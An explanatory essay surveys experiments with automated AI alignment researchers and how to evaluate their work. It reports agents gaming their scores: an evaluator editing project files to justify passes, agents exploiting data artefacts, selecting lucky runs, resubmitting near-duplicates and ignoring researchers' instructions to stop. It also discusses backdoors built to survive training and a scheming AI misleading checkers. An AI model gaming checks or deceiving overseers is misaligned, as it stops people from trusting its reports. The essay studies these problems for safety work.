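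The evaluator found at least one reproducibility problem in over 90% of the projects, including human ones. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 that they had missed. Two restricted versions, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it, agreed with the experts much less often. But even the full evaluator needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

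### A score instead of a known answer

Anthropic's first automated alignment researchers worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This task stands in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen and colleagues chose the task partly because they could grade results without knowing the best method.

Their score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let $w$ be the weak model's accuracy, $c$ the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and $s$ its accuracy after training with the method under test. Then

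$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

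No known method had this score when the agents started, so they could not have recalled one. But the human score of 0.23 measures how well existing methods worked after a week of tuning, not what the two researchers could have invented with the same 800 hours.

People also contributed to the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. In preliminary tests, more detailed guidance made agents do worse, whether they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

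Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' best methods to other datasets, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. One recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It raised the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw good enough signals from the larger model, so the method may not have caused the failure. Still, a method that works only on the models and data used to find it is a much smaller discovery than a PGR of 0.97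 suggests.

The agents also gamed the score in several ways the researchers had not predicted. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky runs and found ways to obtain the answers without using the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so luck could have raised the scores of even the legitimate entries. The transfer to mathematics is therefore more convincing than the original score.

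### How new the winning methods were

The table lists the methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail. The last column gives each method's main components, most of which are standard techniques.

| Method | PGR | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategies | 0.93 | A search for a "truth direction" inside the model; random changes to its weights, with selection |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | A statistical model of the teacher's errors; repeated re-estimation of the labels |
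| Overlap density | 0.75 | Comparison of each example with its nearest neighbours inside the strong model |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Training on the teacher's most confident labels, then on everything |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Less trust in labels that the model finds hard to learn |

The highest-scoring of these methods starts with CCS, a technique that searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern separating true from false, without using any labels. The method then gives more weight to training examples on which this pattern and the weak teacher agree. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the model's weights and favours those that make the model's judgements confident and consistent, so that a model that ranks answer A above answer B still does so when their order is swapped. It repeats this whole process 16 times and combines the results.

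CCS, evolution strategies and expectation-maximisation (EM) already existed, so the agents' contribution, like Swanson's, was to choose and combine existing ideas. Wen and colleagues say they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail, and they describe a few of the ideas, such as overlap density, as "alien". But their surprise is weaker evidence of novelty than a thorough search for prior art, and a high PGR is not evidence of novelty.

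### Ten alignment failures

A larger experiment followed in August (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Teams of five agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each problem, they tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean, across the benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The geometric mean was used so that an agent could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero.

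According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Chen and colleagues then made three further checks:

- **A withheld benchmark.** The top method for each problem beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For some problems this was only a new part of a familiar benchmark, such as different games.
- **Invented scenarios.** Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model makes up situations to provoke bad behaviour in another, found improvements on almost every problem.
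- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

These checks answer much of the objection that the agents had only learned to raise particular scores. In a separate comparison, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered.

The check for damage to other abilities was weaker. A method failed only if it caused a statistically clear drop, which at these sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed.

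Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but Claude's best proposal was ahead of the best human one by only 20%. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct. It favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not test it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

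The agents mostly worked with published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. An AI judge gave the winning sycophancy method a novelty score of 39 out of 100, close to the 36 it gave the human ideas. When the system accepted only methods that the judge considered new, the winning method scored 64 for novelty but did worse in the Petri audit. For power seeking, the same rule produced a method that did much better in the audit.

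This knowledge of the literature would count as leakage in a rediscovery test, but here it was useful and legitimate because the task was to make a model behave better by any permitted means. A laboratory with the same goal may not care whether a method is new. But such success is little evidence that agents could solve a problem for which the literature offers no good starting point.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This result was much better than the one from the production test in April, but Sonnet 5 optimised for a Petri audit and the result was also measured with one, so it lacks the independent check that the smaller models had.

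### Questions without an answer key

All ten problems already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so agents working on them would have no score to improve. Those failures may include the most dangerous ones. There is also no score for whether a new model is safe to deploy, which is the question that matters most to a developer.

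Bowkis and colleagues describe how automated alignment research could produce a wrong answer to that question even if no agent intends any harm. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes that reviewers can spot and ten that they can't. Training it on the reviewers' feedback removes the mistakes they can spot, so its work looks flawless even though the other ten remain. Agents may also make errors that no human colleague would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the experiment to the model being tested.

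In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists, for example, believed in the aether for decades before giving it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because a wrong conclusion about safety might lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Take ten experiments, each of which is twice as likely to give a reassuring result if a model is safe as if it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. All ten are reassuring. Starting from even odds and treating the experiments as independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to $1/(1+2^{10})$, or about 0.1%. But suppose they all depend on one assumption about how models work, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model would pass as easily as a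 safe one. The probability that the model is unsafe is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 2^{-10} + 0.2}{1 + 0.8 \times 2^{-10} + 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agent could rediscover ten separate results correctly and still be unreliable when combining them. Rediscovery tests normally grade one finding at a time.

Known results are still useful here. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects completed after their knowledge cutoff, because people now know how the difficult judgements in those projects turned out. Using older, weaker models would make more projects available. The shadow evaluation on personas was one such test, and its reviewer rejected the agent's paper. However, completed projects are a selected sample, like other known results.

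### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by checking its arguments or, if they can't follow them, by asking who wrote it, what else the author has written and who reviewed it. Most judgements combine both kinds of evaluation. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because few people could invent one so consistent. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligent suspect.

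A rediscovery test evaluates the agent's process, since the answer is already known. A correct answer gives people some reason to trust the agent on questions where they can't check its output. Carlsmith treats this as a question about generalisation and suggests testing it in steps. If people can check problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1, see whether its performance carries over to level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3.

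For alignment research, this would mean starting with tasks that have a clear score and moving to completed projects that required more judgement. The results so far suggest that agents do worse as tasks require more judgement. Agents have done very well at improving benchmark scores, but agents in Station recovered far fewer of the findings that explain a pattern than of the findings that establish one. No one has run the whole sequence with the same agent, so differences between the tests may account for part of the drop.

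Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about experimental alignment research, where researchers can keep testing their ideas with experiments, as in biology or physics. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Held-out results could also help check conceptual research. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result in it with an AI's help. Success would show both that the AI is capable and that the method of supervision works.

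This approach has a serious weakness if the AI is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goal. A scheming AI could do excellent work wherever it expected people to check, and mislead them or hold back elsewhere. Its record on known results would then be no guide to its work on open questions.

### Reading the agents' logs

Process evaluation can also mean looking at what agents did during a run. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team tried this on three tasks. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred findings, which the system scored and placed on a leaderboard. The team periodically copied an agent's conversation, asked the copy about its goals, and had another model rate how closely the agent's goals and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

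One task was to teach a model sets of invented concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and that another had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky result. This resembled the problem in InnovationEval, but it did not spoil the run as a whole.

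Another task was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests and used them to develop a backdoor that random further training did not remove. A second run went much the same way. Arcadia's team considers this task by far the most successful of the three, and thinks the agents did better work because they could no longer raise their score. If so, agents don't always do worse without a score to pursue, though two runs of one task can't establish that. These agents also had a concrete, testable goal, which many open alignment questions lack.

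The most open-ended task was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI model scored the post. The agents soon worked out that the scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text until they got a high one. The researchers told them to do better science, but the agents kept following the original instruction to raise the score. One agent started collecting data from a research forum after a restart cleared its memory of the conversation, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since they fixed the post's conclusion in advance.

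The researcher had dismissed a repeat of this run as worthless, but the check-ins showed that it contained stretches of real research. People's impressions were therefore too favourable about the concepts task and too harsh about this one. The logs were also hard to read, because the agents used more and more private jargon to describe their work as a run went on. The check-ins helped because the agents were often frank about what they were doing, but Arcadia's team warns that an agent could lie in its answers.
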